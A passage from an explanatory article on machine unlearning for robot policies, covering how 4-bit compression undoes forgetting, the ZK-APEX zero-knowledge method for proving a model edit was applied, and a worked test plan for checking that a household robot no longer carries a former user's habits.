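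| SalUn | 89 / 87 / 78 | 12 / 8 / 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 93 / 82 / 80 | 5 / 12 / 16 |
| NPO | 90 / 85 / 82 | 8 / 10 / 13 |
| VLA-Forget | 93 / 91 / 88 | 5 / 6 / 8 |

Compressing the policies to 4 bits undid some of the forgetting with every method. At full precision, gradient ascent and VLA-Forget had the same forget loss and violation rate. At 4 bits, gradient ascent had twice as many violations as VLA-Forget. Testing only the uncompressed policies would have missed this difference.

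After compression to 4 bits, VLA-Forget lost 5 points of forgetting, the least of any method, but SSD lost only 6, and results typically vary by one to three points between runs. The researchers do not report results for a compressed policy that had never learned the unwanted behaviour, so some of the extra safety violations may come from compression making the robot clumsier. Clumsiness would not explain the lower forget loss, since a clumsier policy should predict the forgotten actions worse.

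### What ZK-APEX can prove

The tests so far require access to the policy, which its owner may not want to give. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that distributes a model to many devices, which each personalise their copy with private data. The company later has to edit the model to remove some of its own training data. It wants proof that every device has applied the edit, but the devices should not have to reveal their personalised weights.

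The method works as follows:

1. The company finds the weights that matter most for the data it wants to remove and publishes a list of them.
2. The device sets those weights to zero. It then adjusts its remaining weights by a fixed formula to protect what it has learned from its user.
3. The device publishes a commitment to its weights before and after the edit. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the contents without showing them.
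4. The device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the second set of weights follows from the first by the agreed steps. The company can check it without seeing either set.

In their main test, Maheri and colleagues personalised an image classifier on sketches and then removed 33,600 of the original training images. Accuracy on the removed data fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, compared with 50.1% after exact retraining. Accuracy on the user's data barely changed, from 81.0% to 80.9%. The proof took about two hours to produce and ten minutes to check, and it used 400 megabytes of storage. The researchers also produced proofs for parts of the model on an iPhone. They did not test a robot policy.

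The proof shows that the device carried out the agreed edit, but not that the edit made the model forget anything. The researchers measured forgetting separately, with accuracy and membership tests. The device may also keep a copy of the old weights, because the method does not cover secure deletion. The company can require every later prediction to come from the committed new weights, but it needs other safeguards to enforce this.

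For the household robot, the method would help if a stranger withdrew recordings from the manufacturer's base policy and the manufacturer wanted every robot to apply the same edit. It would not help A, because it removes the company's data and its second step is designed to preserve what the robot learned from its user, which is what A wants removed.

If the manufacturer resets the robot to the factory weights, there is a simpler check. The manufacturer can publish a checksum, a short number calculated from the factory file, and the robot's software can calculate the checksum of the weights it has loaded to see whether the two match. A and B would still have to trust the software to report the true result.

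### A test plan for the household robot

Suppose A has moved out, B has taught the robot for several months, and the operator has edited the policy to remove A's influence. The membership test requires recordings of A that are never used in training, so the operator needs to set them aside while A is still teaching. If A agrees, the software can train on 30 of A's 40 demonstrations and hold back the other 10, as in the cup experiment.

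The operator also needs retrained policies for comparison. Each starts from the factory weights and repeats everyone's training except A's, in the original order and with a new random seed. Three are enough for a rough floor, and 19 allow the combined test to reach a p-value of 0.05.

The robot should then attempt its tasks using the version of the policy that B will use, with the weights already compressed. The operator should put the unedited, edited and retrained policies in random order and have somebody score the videos without knowing which policy each one shows. The scorer notes separately whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so in A's way.

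| Test | Amount | If the result is bad | If the result is good, the operator can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put plates away from 20 familiar starting positions | 20 trips with each of the three policies | The habit remains, or the edit has damaged the skill | "We found no large difference from a retrained robot in these positions" |
| Start from new positions and use different requests | 75 trips with the edited policy | The edit works only in familiar situations | "The habit probably appears in fewer than 5% of trips like these" |
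| Do tasks A never taught, such as carrying laundry | 20 trips with the edited policy and 20 with a retrained one for each task | A's habits have spread beyond the edited task | "We found no large difference on these tasks" |
| Repeat the first test after several rounds of B's corrections | 20 trips with the edited policy | The habit returns with further training | "The edit lasted through this much training" |
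| Compare actions and test for membership | 19 retrained policies, no trips | The policy is not equivalent to a retrained one | "These tests did not distinguish the policy from a retrained one" |

The figure of 75 trips comes from the same kind of 95% interval that Li, Zhang and colleagues use. If a habit never appears in n trips, the upper limit for its true rate is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 16% after 20 trips and just under 5% after 75. The limit applies only to the mix of positions and requests that the operator tested, and it rises if the habit appears once.

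If B wants the habit to stop, the goal is a count of zero, but removing A's influence means matching the retrained policies. If those policies use the low cupboard half the time, 20 trips will give a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%, and even 100 trips will give 40% to 60%. The operator can therefore rule out a strong remaining habit with fairly few trips, but ruling out a slight preference takes many more.

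The trials and the membership test may well disagree, as they did in the cup experiment. If the robot passes every trial but the membership test still identifies A's recordings, the operator can tell B that the habit has stopped in the situations tested, but can't tell A that the policy no longer depends on those recordings. If the robot fails the trials, it needs repair whatever its AUC on the membership test.

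A policy that passes every test has only matched the retrained reference. If B corrected the robot by nudging it, the retrained policies also contain some of A's influence, and these tests won't detect it. To make a stronger claim, the operator has to rely on how the policy was made. If A was the only teacher and the factory policy never used A's data, restoring the factory weights removes A's influence from the policy completely, and the operator can check the file instead of running the trials.

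B can run the trips alone, using a list of starting positions and a phone to film each trip. The membership test and the comparison of actions need A's recordings and access to the policy, so the operator has to run them before deleting either. The operator should then delete all 40 of A's recordings, including the ten that were not used in training, along with the unedited policy and every other saved copy that learned from A.
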